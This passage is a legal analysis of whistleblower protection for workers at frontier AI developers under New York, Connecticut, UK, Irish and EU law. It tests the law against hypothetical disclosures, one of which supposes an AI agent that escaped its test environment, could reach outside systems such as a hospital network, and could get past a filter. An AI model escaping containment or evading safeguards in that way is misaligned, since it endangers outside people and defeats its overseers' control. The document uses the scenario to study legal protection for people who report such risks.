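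The 2022 amendment made the two requirements alternatives. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, requires the employee to reasonably believe either that the practice violates a law, rule or regulation or that it poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The engineer in A can now rely on the danger alone. The amendment also removed the public-interest condition from reports of violations, so an employee can report a breach of law that harms nobody outside the company.

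The law covers former employees and individual contractors, and it applies "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties". A safety tester therefore has the same protection as anyone else when she reports what she found in a test. The law also protects her if she refuses to take part in the dangerous activity, for example by declining to restart the agent.

An employee can report to a supervisor or to a public body. A supervisor is anyone in the company who can direct her work or has managerial authority to correct the problem. Public bodies include Congress, state legislatures, courts, police forces and government agencies at every level, along with the members and employees of many of them. A government scientist who studies AI risk should therefore count as a public body, although the same scientist might not be an eligible recipient under the federal contractor statutes.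 The list doesn't include newspapers or private evaluators.

Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip this step in any of five situations:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment
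- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to her or someone else
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the practice

The engineer in A could argue that the danger is imminent while the agent is running. The exception for cases where a supervisor already knows of the problem will probably be more useful at an AI company, where the dispute is usually about whether to act.

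Her main difficulty is the phrase "public health or safety". An agent that could enter a hospital's network plainly threatens safety, but one that could only copy files from a software archive may threaten only property. If New York courts read "substantial and specific" as the Federal Circuit did in the *Chambers* cases, she will also need evidence that the harm is likely and fairly near. She should say which outside systems the agent could reach and who depends on them.

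Section 740 doesn't mention non-disclosure agreements or trade secrets. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, only if they do so solely to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". The engineer in A suspects no violation. New York law may stop her company from dismissing her for the report, but if she attaches confidential test logs, the company might still sue her for disclosing them. She could reduce this risk by describing the danger without giving technical details, though that would make it harder for officials to judge whether she is right.

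Under section 740, an employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. A court can order the company to reinstate her, compensate her for lost pay and benefits, and cover her legal fees. It can add punitive damages if the violation was wilful. The civil penalty is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The company can defend itself by showing that it acted for another reason, and it doesn't need the clear and convincing proof that federal contractors must provide. If a court finds that her claim had no basis in law or fact, it can order her to pay the company's legal fees.

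AI workers in New York depend on the general law, Section 740, because the state has no special one for them. The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, originally had a section protecting employees, contractors and subcontractors. The legislature removed it in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Section 740 covers individual contractors, but it protects only reports about "the employer". A tester employed by an outside evaluation company would be reporting on her employer's client, so she might have no protection if her employer dismissed her to please the client.

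New York's wording is among the better options for a developer's own employees. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends it as the ideal for AI bills and treats California's catastrophic-risk threshold as a lower standard for such bills. Illinois has similar wording in a law that also covers employees generally.

### Connecticut: matters of public concern

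Few employees of frontier developers work in Connecticut, so its general law matters here mainly as a legal model. The First Amendment of the US Constitution restrains the government, and a private company can ordinarily dismiss an employee for what she says. But Connecticut's current section 31-51q makes any employer liable for disciplining or dismissing an employee because she exercised her free speech rights under the federal or state constitution (Connecticut General Assembly, *Employment Regulation*, 2026). She loses this protection if her speech substantially interferes with her job performance or her working relationship with the employer. CT Lawyer's *Emerging Questions for Connecticut's Employee Free Speech Statute* (2023) describes the state as "almost entirely unique" in giving such broad protection to private employees.

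The section's test comes from cases about government employees. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher who had written to a newspaper criticising the board's handling of money. The US Supreme Court ruled for him and held that judges must weigh an employee's interest in commenting on matters of public concern against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. *Connick v. Myers* (1983) added a preliminary question. If the speech doesn't relate to a political, social or other concern of the community, courts need not examine the reasons for the dismissal. Most complaints about pay or a transfer fail at this stage. An employee who spoke on a matter of public concern can still lose if the speech disrupted the employer's work too much.

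*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) created an exception for duty speech. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo saying that a sworn statement used to obtain a search warrant contained serious errors. He said his superiors punished him for it. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the memo because writing it was part of his job. The Court reasoned that an employer is entitled to control work it has commissioned.

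Connecticut's Supreme Court applied this exception to private companies in *Schumann v. Dianon Systems* (2012), at least for claims based on the First Amendment. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), it declined to apply the exception to claims based on the state constitution. Richard Trusz was in charge of valuing properties held by the company's investment funds. He told management that some valuations were wrong, that his unit had too few staff and that the company owed corrections to its investors. A compliance officer and an outside auditor confirmed errors but thought them too small to require corrections. The company dismissed Trusz in 2008. A federal court hearing his case asked the state court only whether *Garcetti* applied, not whether he should win.

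The court said no for several reasons. It thought the line between speaking as a citizen and speaking as an employee was artificial. It repeated an example from Justice David Souter's dissent in *Garcetti*, in which a teacher who complains to the principal about hiring policy is protected, but a personnel officer who objects to discrimination in hiring is not. It also found that *Garcetti* encourages employees to complain outside the workplace before trying to solve the problem inside it, because speech to outsiders is more likely to be protected. The court also reasoned that the employees who know most about a dangerous practice are often those whose job is to deal with it.

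The court adopted Souter's proposed stricter form of the balancing test instead of *Garcetti*. An employee who speaks as part of her job can win only if she speaks about official dishonesty, deliberately unconstitutional action, other serious wrongdoing, or threats to health and safety. The test doesn't protect mere policy disagreements. UBS objected that employers need a clear rule, and that the public has less interest in private businesses' affairs than in the government's. The court answered that judges have trouble applying *Garcetti* too, and that even *Garcetti* may protect a letter to a newspaper about the same facts.

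The choice between these rules could decide the case of a safety tester at an AI company. Suppose her job is to look for dangerous behaviour in new models, and she writes to her manager that an agent has found a way out of its test environment. Under *Garcetti* the message is unprotected because writing it is part of her job. An accountant at the same company who happened to see the logs and sent the same message could have a claim. Tomek Korbak defended his contacts with METR by saying that talking to them was his job. Under *Garcetti* that defence would become the employer's best argument. Under *Trusz* the tester can rely on the threat to safety, and her manager is a suitable person to tell.

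A tester in Connecticut still has less protection than one in New York. The Connecticut Supreme Court indicated that the test doesn't protect inaccurate speech, so a careful report that turns out to be wrong may be riskier there than under a law that requires only reasonable belief. If she writes that the company should delay a release for another month of testing, the company can call this a policy disagreement.

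Connecticut's law allows a wider range of recipients, because section 31-51q does not specify who they must be. A warning to METR or a newspaper could qualify, although a tester who passed on trade secrets would probably fail the condition about her working relationship with the company.

Connecticut's statute gives employees weak protection against punishments short of dismissal. *First Amendment Protection Under Connecticut's Free Speech Statute* (Anderson 2025) reports that most courts interpret "discipline" so narrowly that an employer can withdraw a promised promotion or bonus without liability. This gap would be serious at a frontier developer, where a company could impose a very large financial penalty on an engineer by leaving her out of the next round of share awards. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year,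 roughly half of it in equity.

Connecticut has also adopted a provision specifically for frontier AI, which according to Freshfields took effect on October 1, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) compares it to SB 53. The Connecticut provision forbids frontier developers to have any rule or contract that lets them punish certain employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of such a risk. The provision thus specifically protects the people whom *Garcetti* would exclude.

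### The four test disclosures

The table applies to an employee who has told a permitted recipient and, in New York, given any notice the law requires. It covers only the three general statutes.

| Disclosure | California, section 1102.5 | New York, section 740 | Connecticut, section 31-51q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an agent could reach outside computers | No | Yes, if the danger is specific enough and threatens health or safety | Probably |
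| B: the company skipped promised tests | Yes, if SB 53 binds the company to its framework | Yes from January 2027, and arguably now | Probably, if the company misled the public |
| C: a product harms individual users | Only if the harm suggests a breach of law | Probably | Probably |
| D: the company cut a researcher's bonus | Perhaps, as unpaid wages | Perhaps, as unpaid wages | No |

In California, the result in B depends on SB 53, which requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Section 1102.5 therefore protects an employee who reports that such a developer skipped a promised test. She doesn't have to show that the test would have found anything. Bullock and Arnold's objection applies here in a weaker form, because employees have fewer violations to report if their company promises fewer tests.

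The RAISE Act will create similar violations in New York when it takes effect in January 2027. An employee there could argue that a breach of California's SB 53 already counts, because section 740 covers violations of any "federal, state or local statute" and doesn't specify that the state must be New York. Connecticut doesn't require developers to adopt safety frameworks, but an employee there doesn't need to report a violation. If the company told the public that it had run the tests when it had not, she can report dishonesty, which the *Trusz* test covers even if running the tests was her job.

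C again has the advantage that the harm has already happened, and New York's exception for the welfare of minors lets the employee go directly to a public body. A company might argue that harm to a few vulnerable users is not a danger to the *public*, which is more persuasive if she knows of only one case. In California, she would have to connect the harm to a legal duty, such as a consumer-protection rule. In Connecticut, the mental health of children who use a popular product is very likely a matter of public concern.

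In D, breaking the contract does not in itself violate a statute, but state wage laws can treat an earned bonus as wages, and failing to pay wages violates those laws. The researcher may therefore have a protected disclosure in California, although the engineer in A does not. New York's old law required a danger to the public and would have excluded the bonus complaint, but the 2022 amendment removed that requirement. Connecticut still excludes the complaint, since under *Connick* a dispute over one person's pay is a private matter. California's public-policy claim probably excludes it too, because under *Foley* the researcher would have to show a benefit to the public at large.

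## United Kingdom and Ireland: similar laws with and without a public-interest test

From 2001 until 2013, British law could protect a researcher who complained only about her own bonus, as in disclosure D. Parliament then added a public-interest test to exclude such complaints. Ireland enacted a similar law in 2014 without the test, and in 2021 its Supreme Court held that a butcher's complaint about his own pain could qualify for protection. Both laws cover private companies and protect warnings of danger to people whether or not anyone has broken a law. The engineer in disclosure A therefore has a good chance of protection in either country, and the public-interest test matters more for some of her colleagues.

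### The British list of wrongdoings

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, the main employment statute for England, Wales and Scotland. Section 43B lists what a worker may report. According to the government's guidance *Whistleblowing* (2026), the list now has seven items:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
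- danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment
- deliberate concealment of any of these

The worker must reasonably believe that her information tends to show that one of these things has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. Since 2013 she must also reasonably believe that her disclosure "is made in the public interest".

The list includes danger to health or safety separately from breach of a legal obligation, so a worker can report a danger even if it breaks no law. In a footnote to the Court of Appeal's *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017), the leading judgment on the section, Lord Justice Underhill observed that lawyers call everything on the list "wrongdoing", even though some items could arise without anyone being at fault.

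The British wording is also broader than the American "substantial and specific danger", because one endangered person is enough and section 43B sets no minimum level of harm. It may also suit low-probability risks better than the *Chambers* decisions do. A researcher who foresees a small chance of mass casualties has to believe that people are likely to be *endangered*, not that they are likely to die. For example, people living below a dam with a 2 per cent chance of bursting this year are in danger now. A tribunal might still find the researcher's forecast too speculative, especially if it concerns models that the company has not yet trained.

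A report can also qualify if the worker is reasonably mistaken about the law. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), an employee reported what he took to be criminal incitement to religious hatred. No such offence existed at the time, but the Court of Appeal held that his report qualified because his mistake was reasonable. The same rule could apply to an engineer who reasonably but wrongly believes that her company would commit a crime if its AI agent entered someone else's computer.

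A dismissed employee who claims as a whistleblower doesn't need the qualifying period of employment required for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. The usual cap on compensation doesn't apply, and in some cases she can ask for interim relief before the full hearing. These advantages gave employees an incentive to present ordinary workplace disputes as whistleblowing.

### Why Parliament added the test in 2013

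In *Parkins v Sodexho* (2001), an employer dismissed an employee who had complained about having to operate a machine without supervision. The employee had called this a breach of his employment contract as well as a matter of health and safety. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a "legal obligation" in section 43B could arise from an employment contract. Any worker who reasonably believed that her employer had broken her contract could then claim to be a whistleblower. This covered many complaints, because British employment contracts include a broad duty of trust and confidence.

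The government considered this contrary to the purpose of the 1998 Act. In 2012 the parliamentary committee examining its bill discussed excluding only a "private contractual obligation which is owed solely to that worker". The responsible minister, Norman Lamb, opposed this and wanted a general public-interest test instead. He pointed out that a breach of a worker's own contract might have wider implications, and that the complaint in *Parkins* could have been presented as a health and safety issue anyway.

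Parliament agreed, and the test took effect in June 2013. Although the problem had been complaints about contracts, the test applies to every item on the list, so a worker who reports a crime or a lethal hazard has to meet the same test as one who reports an unpaid bonus.

The same legislation made motive less important. Until 2013 most disclosures had to be in good faith, and under a 2004 decision a worker could lose if she acted mainly out of personal antagonism. Bad faith no longer defeats a claim, but a tribunal can reduce compensation by up to 25 per cent because of it. A safety researcher who resents a missed promotion can therefore still win, although she may receive less.

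### *Chesterton v Nurmohamed*

Mohamed Nurmohamed ran the Mayfair office of Chestertons, a privately owned firm of London estate agents. In 2013 the firm began to base much of its sales staff's commission on whether their department reached its budgeted profit. Nurmohamed went through the internal accounts and concluded that the firm was making his office look less profitable to pay less commission. One set of figures included a cost for staff bonuses that nobody had received. He told a director that the firm was deliberately misstating £2 million to £3 million of costs and liabilities across its offices, and that this affected the earnings of more than 100 senior managers. The firm dismissed him that October.

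The employment tribunal found his belief genuine and reasonable, without deciding whether he was right about the accounts. It recognised that he was most concerned about himself, but accepted that he also had the other managers in mind. It considered 100 of them a large enough section of the public.

On appeal, the company argued that a disclosure must serve the interests of someone outside the workplace. On that view, a report that a large employer was underpaying thousands of workers for their holidays would be a private matter. Public Concern at Work, a whistleblowing charity that intervened in the case, argued that a disclosure should qualify if it served the interests of anyone besides the worker who made it, because people need to know in advance whether the law will protect them.

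Underhill rejected the charity's rule as mechanical. Under it, a complaint about holiday pay would be unprotected one day and protected the next because the company had hired a second person with the same problem. He was initially attracted to the company's argument, since a private interest doesn't obviously become a public one when 2,000 people share it. In the end he was "not prepared to say never", though he told tribunals to be cautious about finding a public interest from numbers alone. Lord Justice Beatson thought the company's rule would also discourage disclosures.

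The court said that tribunals should look at all the circumstances, and that four considerations proposed by Nurmohamed's barrister might help:

- how many people's interests the disclosure serves
- how important those interests are, and how seriously the wrongdoing affects them
- whether the wrongdoing was deliberate
- how large or prominent the alleged wrongdoer is

The court ruled for Nurmohamed, who had alleged that a prominent business deliberately misstated large sums. It held that these features supported the tribunal's conclusion even if the tribunal had relied only on the number of people affected.

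Under the judgment, a tribunal must ask whether the worker's view of the public interest was reasonable, and must not substitute its own. The public interest doesn't have to be her main motive, and she can offer better reasons at the hearing than those she had when she made the disclosure. But she must have believed at the time that the disclosure was in the public interest.

As the charity said, this approach makes results hard to predict. But the four considerations are mainly for disclosures about a worker's own contract or some other personal matter, so much of the uncertainty is in disputes about pay and conditions. A warning that a model could injure strangers is a public matter even without 100 affected colleagues.

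The government's guidance on the public-interest test could mislead someone with a workplace dispute. It says that the wrongdoing will generally affect others besides the worker, "for example, other colleagues or the public". A worker who read no further might conclude that one affected colleague is enough, but the Court of Appeal rejected that rule.

Two later cases show how the test applies to borderline complaints. In *Ibrahim v HCA International* (2019), an interpreter at a private hospital had complained about false rumours that he had breached patients' confidentiality. He lost because the tribunal had found that he wanted only to clear his own name, even though patient confidentiality is a public concern. An AI researcher who protests that she did not leak her company's secrets could lose for the same reason. In *Dobbie v Felton* (2021), a solicitor had reported that his firm was overcharging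 one client, and a tribunal held that this was a private matter. The Employment Appeal Tribunal allowed his appeal and sent the case back, because wrongdoing that affects a single person can still concern the public.

### The four disclosures at a London laboratory

The engineer in A should meet the public-interest test easily, since the people at risk are outside the company. Fitting her warning into the list in section 43B is harder, and, as in New York, harder still if the agent endangers only property. She would then have to argue that a crime or a breach of a legal obligation was likely, because the list has no item for lawful damage to property or to the economy, however large.

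In B, a published promise to run tests is not necessarily a legal obligation. However, section 43B covers breaches of foreign law, including breaches by someone other than the worker's employer. An employee in London could therefore report a breach of California's SB 53 by her company's American parent, if the statute binds the parent to its safety framework. She would have a reasonable argument that her disclosure was in the public interest if a prominent developer had deliberately skipped a test for dangerous capabilities. The argument would be weaker if the company had run a minor test a week late. Lamb gave small breaches of health and safety law as an example of disclosures that do not interest the wider public.

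C is strong because section 43B protects reports of danger to "any individual", and a chatbot that worsens a user's mental illness endangers that user's health. After *Dobbie*, the company can't defeat the claim just by showing that the employee knew of only one case.

D fails the public-interest test, though the breach of contract is still on the list. The result could change if the researcher reported that the company had falsified the figures behind hundreds of employees' bonuses, which would closely resemble Nurmohamed's case. A frontier developer could similarly misstate the figures that determine the value of its employees' shares.

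British law also protects workers who report wrongdoing by someone other than their employer. A tester at an outside evaluation company could report a client's dangerous model to her own managers or to the client. If her employer dismissed her to please the client, she would have a claim under British law, but she might not have one under New York's.

### Prescribed persons and the AI Security Institute

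A worker who reports outside the company must meet stricter conditions. The government designates certain bodies, most of them regulators, as prescribed persons who can receive disclosures on particular subjects. For example, a worker can report financial crime to the Financial Conduct Authority. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the body's remit and that her information is substantially true.

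A general AI risk may fall between these remits. Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a study for the Department for Business and Trade, records complaints that the technology sector has no specific prescribed person. Its evidence dates from late 2023. Public administration, health and financial services accounted for 96 per cent of the qualifying disclosures in prescribed persons' annual reports, although Grant Thornton found problems with the data. Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons, but the rule about remit still applies to disclosures made to them.

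The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, would be a natural recipient for A because its staff could judge whether the warning was correct. But the institute is a prescribed person only if ministers have added it to the Prescribed Persons Order of 2014 with a remit that covers the danger, and they may not have done so. Workers in a government department can also report to a minister, so the institute's own staff have a route that an engineer at a private company lacks.

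Without that designation, the law would treat the institute as an ordinary third party, in the same category as METR or a newspaper. The engineer would have to believe that her information was substantially true, and she could not be acting for personal gain. Going to that recipient would also have to be reasonable. In addition, at least one of the following would have to apply:

- she reasonably believes that she will suffer retaliation if she tells her employer or a prescribed person
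- there is no prescribed person, and she reasonably believes that her employer would conceal or destroy evidence
- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing
- the failure is exceptionally serious

An earlier report to the employer is usually the easiest of these to satisfy. An engineer who tells her manager about the agent, gets no response and then contacts the institute has met that requirement, but she still has to show that going outside the company was reasonable. If the agent could reach a hospital's systems within days, she might also argue that the failure was exceptionally serious. The statute doesn't define "exceptionally serious", so a tribunal would decide whether the failure qualified only after she had made the disclosure.

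These rules matter to someone in Tomek Korbak's position. A safety researcher in London who warned METR without her company's authorisation would have to meet the conditions for disclosures to third parties, even though METR's staff would understand the warning better than most regulators.

### The 2025 review and reform since

In 2023, the government commissioned Grant Thornton to gather evidence on how well the whistleblowing law was working. The researchers reviewed 67 publications, interviewed 35 people and held six focus groups. They warned that the material was skewed towards complaints about the law, partly because people whose employers resolve their concerns are hard to find.

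Whistleblowers, employers and prescribed persons all described "public interest" as vague. Some publications argued that workers may stay silent because they can't predict whether a tribunal will protect them. One employer's representative found the phrase particularly hard to apply in private companies, and wondered whether the same misconduct might be a public matter if a senior manager committed it but not if a junior employee did. Another thought that public-sector workers could meet the test more easily. This may be less of a problem for AI companies than it sounds, since *Chesterton* concerned a private firm.

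The report lists three possible changes to the test: Parliament could amend the definition, create a statutory code of practice on its meaning, or remove the test. The report's researchers collected these suggestions but didn't assess their cost or likely effect. Removing the test would do little for the engineer in A, who already meets it, and it would again protect researchers who complain only about their own bonuses. A code could help more if it stated that a danger to people outside the company is normally a matter of public interest.

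The report can't show how many workers lose because of the public-interest test. Grant Thornton tried to use a generative AI model to extract the reasons for decisions from 6,784 tribunal documents. It checked the results against 25 cases that researchers had read, found the model too inaccurate and abandoned the analysis.

In April 2026 Parliament added sexual harassment to the list. The law firm Weightmans (2026) notes that workers who report it must still meet the requirements of reasonable belief and public interest.

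### Ireland's law without the test

Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act came into force in July 2014. It covers workers in the public, private and not-for-profit sectors, according to the Department of Public Expenditure and Reform's *Statutory Review of the Protected Disclosures Act 2014*. The original text, in the Irish Statute Book's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), requires a worker to reasonably believe that her information tends to show a "relevant wrongdoing", and to have come across that information in connection with her work. Relevant wrongdoings include crimes, breaches of legal obligations and danger to any individual's health or safety. The definition doesn't mention the public interest, and the Act makes motive irrelevant.

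The Supreme Court first interpreted the Act in the case of Tibor Baranya, a skilled butcher at a meat plant. In September 2015 he told his supervisor that he was in pain and wanted a different job on the production line. Three days later the company dismissed him, saying he had walked off the line. Baranya said he had told his supervisor that the work was causing the pain, and that this was a protected disclosure. The company disputed that he had mentioned the cause.

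An adjudicator, the Labour Court and the High Court all ruled against Baranya. The Labour Court called his complaint a grievance rather than a protected disclosure, a distinction it took from an official code of practice. Mr Justice Hogan of the Supreme Court of Ireland held in *Tibor Baranya v Rosderra Irish Meats Group Ltd* (2021) that the code had misstated the law, because the Act draws no such distinction. He accepted that legislators had expected most disclosures to concern the general public, but found that the definition they wrote was wider. The Labour Court had never established what Baranya said, so the Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether he was a whistleblower.

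The Act tries to exclude contractual disputes: its item on legal obligations leaves out those that arise from the worker's contract. Byrnes (2022) explains in *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* that Hogan thought this exclusion largely ineffective, because the same breach of contract may also violate a statute such as the Payment of Wages Act 1991. The bonus complaint in D could therefore have qualified in Ireland, as it may in California and New York.

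Mr Justice Charleton agreed with the result but seemed uneasy. He gave the example of a meat-factory worker who tells a manager that he has cut his foot and needs sick leave. Most people would not call this whistleblowing, yet the Act protected him as much as it would a colleague who reported that the factory was not stunning animals properly. According to Legal-Island, an employment-law publisher, Charleton thought it natural to assume a public-interest requirement but held that judges could not write one into the statute.

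Some observers wanted the legislature to add a public-interest test. IRN, an Irish industrial relations publication, argued in *Baranya decision points to need for public interest test in whistleblower law* (2022) that the Act was open to speculative claims, and noted that a successful worker could receive up to five years' pay.

The legislature chose a narrower exclusion. The *Protected Disclosures (Amendment) Act 2022* does not protect complaints about conflicts between the worker and a colleague that affect only her, or complaints to or about her employer that concern "the worker exclusively". The employer can deal with these through its ordinary grievance procedure. The Act also brought Irish law into line with a European Union directive. Under this exclusion, the worker with the cut foot would probably lose his protection. Baranya's complaint is less clearly excluded, because the same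 work might injure any butcher who did it.

This is close to the solution that Lamb rejected in 2012, but it covers complaints of every kind, so a worker can't avoid it by presenting a contractual dispute as a health and safety issue.

### Where Dublin and London differ

The four test disclosures, as originally stated, have much the same results in both cities. A, B and C can qualify, subject to the same questions about danger and legal obligation, and D cannot. The two laws give different results when the facts change slightly.

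| Variation | London | Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| A, from an engineer who objects only because the fault spoils her experiments | Probably not | Yes |
| A, from a tester at an outside evaluation company | Yes | Doubtful |
| B, where the law required the skipped test but the test was minor | Perhaps not | Yes |
| D, where one other researcher also lost a bonus | Probably not | Perhaps, as unpaid wages |

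The first variation may be the most common at an AI company, because engineers file fault reports every day without thinking about the public. In London, an engineer whose report happened to reveal a danger would need to persuade the tribunal that she believed at the time she was acting in the public interest. A tribunal would often infer this from the seriousness of the fault, but the company could cite a terse message about ruined experiments as evidence against her. In Dublin, she would need only a reasonable belief that her information tends to show a danger. Byrnes adds that, under a 2020 High Court decision, she doesn't even need to have realised she was making a protected disclosure.

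Her report must still contain information. Hogan adopted an English rule from *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), under which an allegation can qualify if it has enough specific factual content. In either country, a report that "the agent can get past the filter" is much more likely to qualify than one that says "our testing is reckless".

Irish law is riskier than British law for some people whose job is to find problems, because it contains an exclusion that British law lacks. The Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), an updated text of the statute, excludes matters that it is the function of the worker or her employer to "detect, investigate or prosecute", unless they involve an act or omission by the employer. A tester inside a frontier developer can usually point to such an act, for example the decision to keep running the agent. A tester at an independent evaluator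 has more difficulty, because her employer's function is to detect dangerous behaviour and the dangerous decision is made by its client. The drafters seem to have had police forces and regulators in mind, and a court might decline to apply the exclusion to a private evaluator.

The variation on D produces the artificial result that Underhill wanted to avoid. If the company underpays only one researcher, the 2022 amendment excludes her complaint. If it underpays two, the complaint no longer concerns only one worker, and either of them might have a protected disclosure under the statute on wages. This is a small drawback in a rule that a worker can understand without a lawyer, and the rule doesn't affect warnings about danger to other people.

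Ireland also addresses the gaps between regulators' remits. The Department of Public Expenditure and Reform's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2022), an unofficial revised text, provides for a Protected Disclosures Commissioner as the recipient of last resort for certain reports. An engineer in Dublin who can't tell which regulator is responsible for an AI agent can at least send her warning to the commissioner, while her colleague in London has to identify a prescribed person with the right remit or meet the stricter conditions for third parties.

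## European Union: breaches of law, the AI Act and the human rights court's public-interest test

Ireland's 2022 amendment also implemented an EU directive that requires every member state to protect whistleblowers in private companies. Unlike Ireland's own law, the directive is breach-based and covers only breaches of EU law. The engineer in disclosure A therefore has to connect her warning to an EU rule, and since August 2026 that rule would most likely come from the EU's AI Act. The European Court of Human Rights is not an EU body and also hears cases against the United Kingdom. It can protect disclosures about lawful conduct, but it weighs the public interest in each one.

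### Which breaches the directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states write into their own law. Member states may go further, as Ireland does. The Netherlands has its own definition of wrongdoing that refers to the public interest.

The directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, whether in the private or public sector, including freelancers, shareholders, contractors' staff, former employees and job applicants. They can also report breaches at other organisations they deal with through their jobs, so a tester at an outside evaluation company can report a client.

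The main limit is the subject of the report. Article 2 lists ten fields of EU law:

- public procurement
- financial services and money laundering
- product safety
- transport safety
- environmental protection
- nuclear safety
- food safety and animal welfare
- public health
- consumer protection
- privacy, personal data and the security of computer networks

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law in ten fields, and an annex lists the relevant laws in each. It also covers breaches that affect the EU's own finances or its internal market, such as cartels.

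According to the preamble to the European Union's directive, the legislators chose areas of law where enforcement was weak, workers reported too little, and breaches could "cause serious harm to the public interest". In effect, they applied a public-interest test once, when they drew up the list, so a worker who reports a breach in one of those areas doesn't have to meet one. Member states may let an authority close a report because the breach is clearly minor, but the worker keeps her protection. A tribunal in London, by contrast, could hold that a trivial breach was not a matter of public interest.

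A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. The second part of this definition extends the directive to schemes that are formally lawful. Suppose a safety duty applies only to models above a certain amount of training compute, and a company divides its training between two subsidiaries so that neither exceeds the threshold. Even if every step were formally lawful, an employee could report the arrangement because it defeats the purpose of the threshold. She could not use this part of the definition to report a danger that no EU rule was written to prevent.

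A breach that hasn't happened yet counts if it is "very likely to occur". The worker also needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it falls within the directive's scope. An honest mistake about either doesn't remove her protection, and neither do her motives, but unsubstantiated rumours don't qualify.

Once a covered worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the company must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds. Retaliation includes a withheld promotion, a bad reference and financial loss, so the company could not easily defend a smaller share award by arguing that it never disciplined her. She is not liable for breaking a non-disclosure agreement or disclosing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to reveal the breach. An employment contract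 cannot waive these rights. Member states must also penalise anyone who hinders reporting, which could include a company that has departing staff sign a broad promise of silence.

The directive is less clear about ordinary messages to a manager. Article 5 defines internal reporting as communicating information on breaches within an organisation, which would include a safety tester's email to her research lead. But Article 6 protects internal reports made "in accordance with Article 7", and Article 7 refers to the official reporting channel that companies with at least 50 workers must set up. A company could argue that the email was part of the tester's job rather than a report. She has a good answer, because the directive doesn't exclude what people say as part of their jobs, but she would be safer if she also sent her finding through the official channel.

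### Danger to the public interest as a condition for going public

A worker can report to her company or go directly to a public authority, and she doesn't have to show any danger in either case. The public interest comes in only if she goes public. Article 15 protects a public disclosure if at least one of these conditions applies:

- she has already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months
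- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success

The danger in the second condition has to come from a breach of law, so a lawful danger doesn't qualify even if it is imminent and irreversible. If there is a breach, the condition suits some AI risks well, because a company can't take back a model's weights once someone has copied them.

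These rules would probably apply to a researcher who warned METR, since the preamble treats giving information to civil society organisations as a way of making it public. A company could avoid the problem by having METR run its internal reporting channel, since the directive lets an outside party do so. That would be close to what *A Right to Warn* requested in 2024.

### What Article 87 of the AI Act adds

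The directive's annex predates the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Until August 2, 2026, an employee of an AI company had protection only if her concern fell within one of the existing fields, for example if the company had trained a model on personal data unlawfully. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, took effect that day and applies the directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation".

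A package of amendments, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It leaves Article 87 unchanged, as it amends nothing between Articles 77 and 95, and it keeps the general starting date of August 2, 2026.

However, the Omnibus temporarily reduced what workers can report. It postponed the Act's duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems that form part of certain regulated products. An employee who reports in 2026 that a hiring system lacks the documentation the Act will require is not reporting a breach of the Act, because that duty doesn't apply yet. The Omnibus did not delay the duties on the most capable general-purpose models.

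A worker might still meet an obstacle in national law. She brings her claim in a national court, usually under the statute that implements the directive, and that statute may not mention the AI Act if it simply copied the directive's annex. She can argue that Article 87 of the Act fills the gap, because the Act is a regulation and applies directly in every member state. The argument is good, but she would take a risk if she were the first to make it.

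### When a safety worry becomes a breach

The most important duties for frontier developers are in Article 55. They apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, if the model poses systemic risk. Roughly, that is a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several American laws. The company must:

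- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure

These duties have applied since August 2025, although a model that was already on the market by then has until August 2027 to comply.

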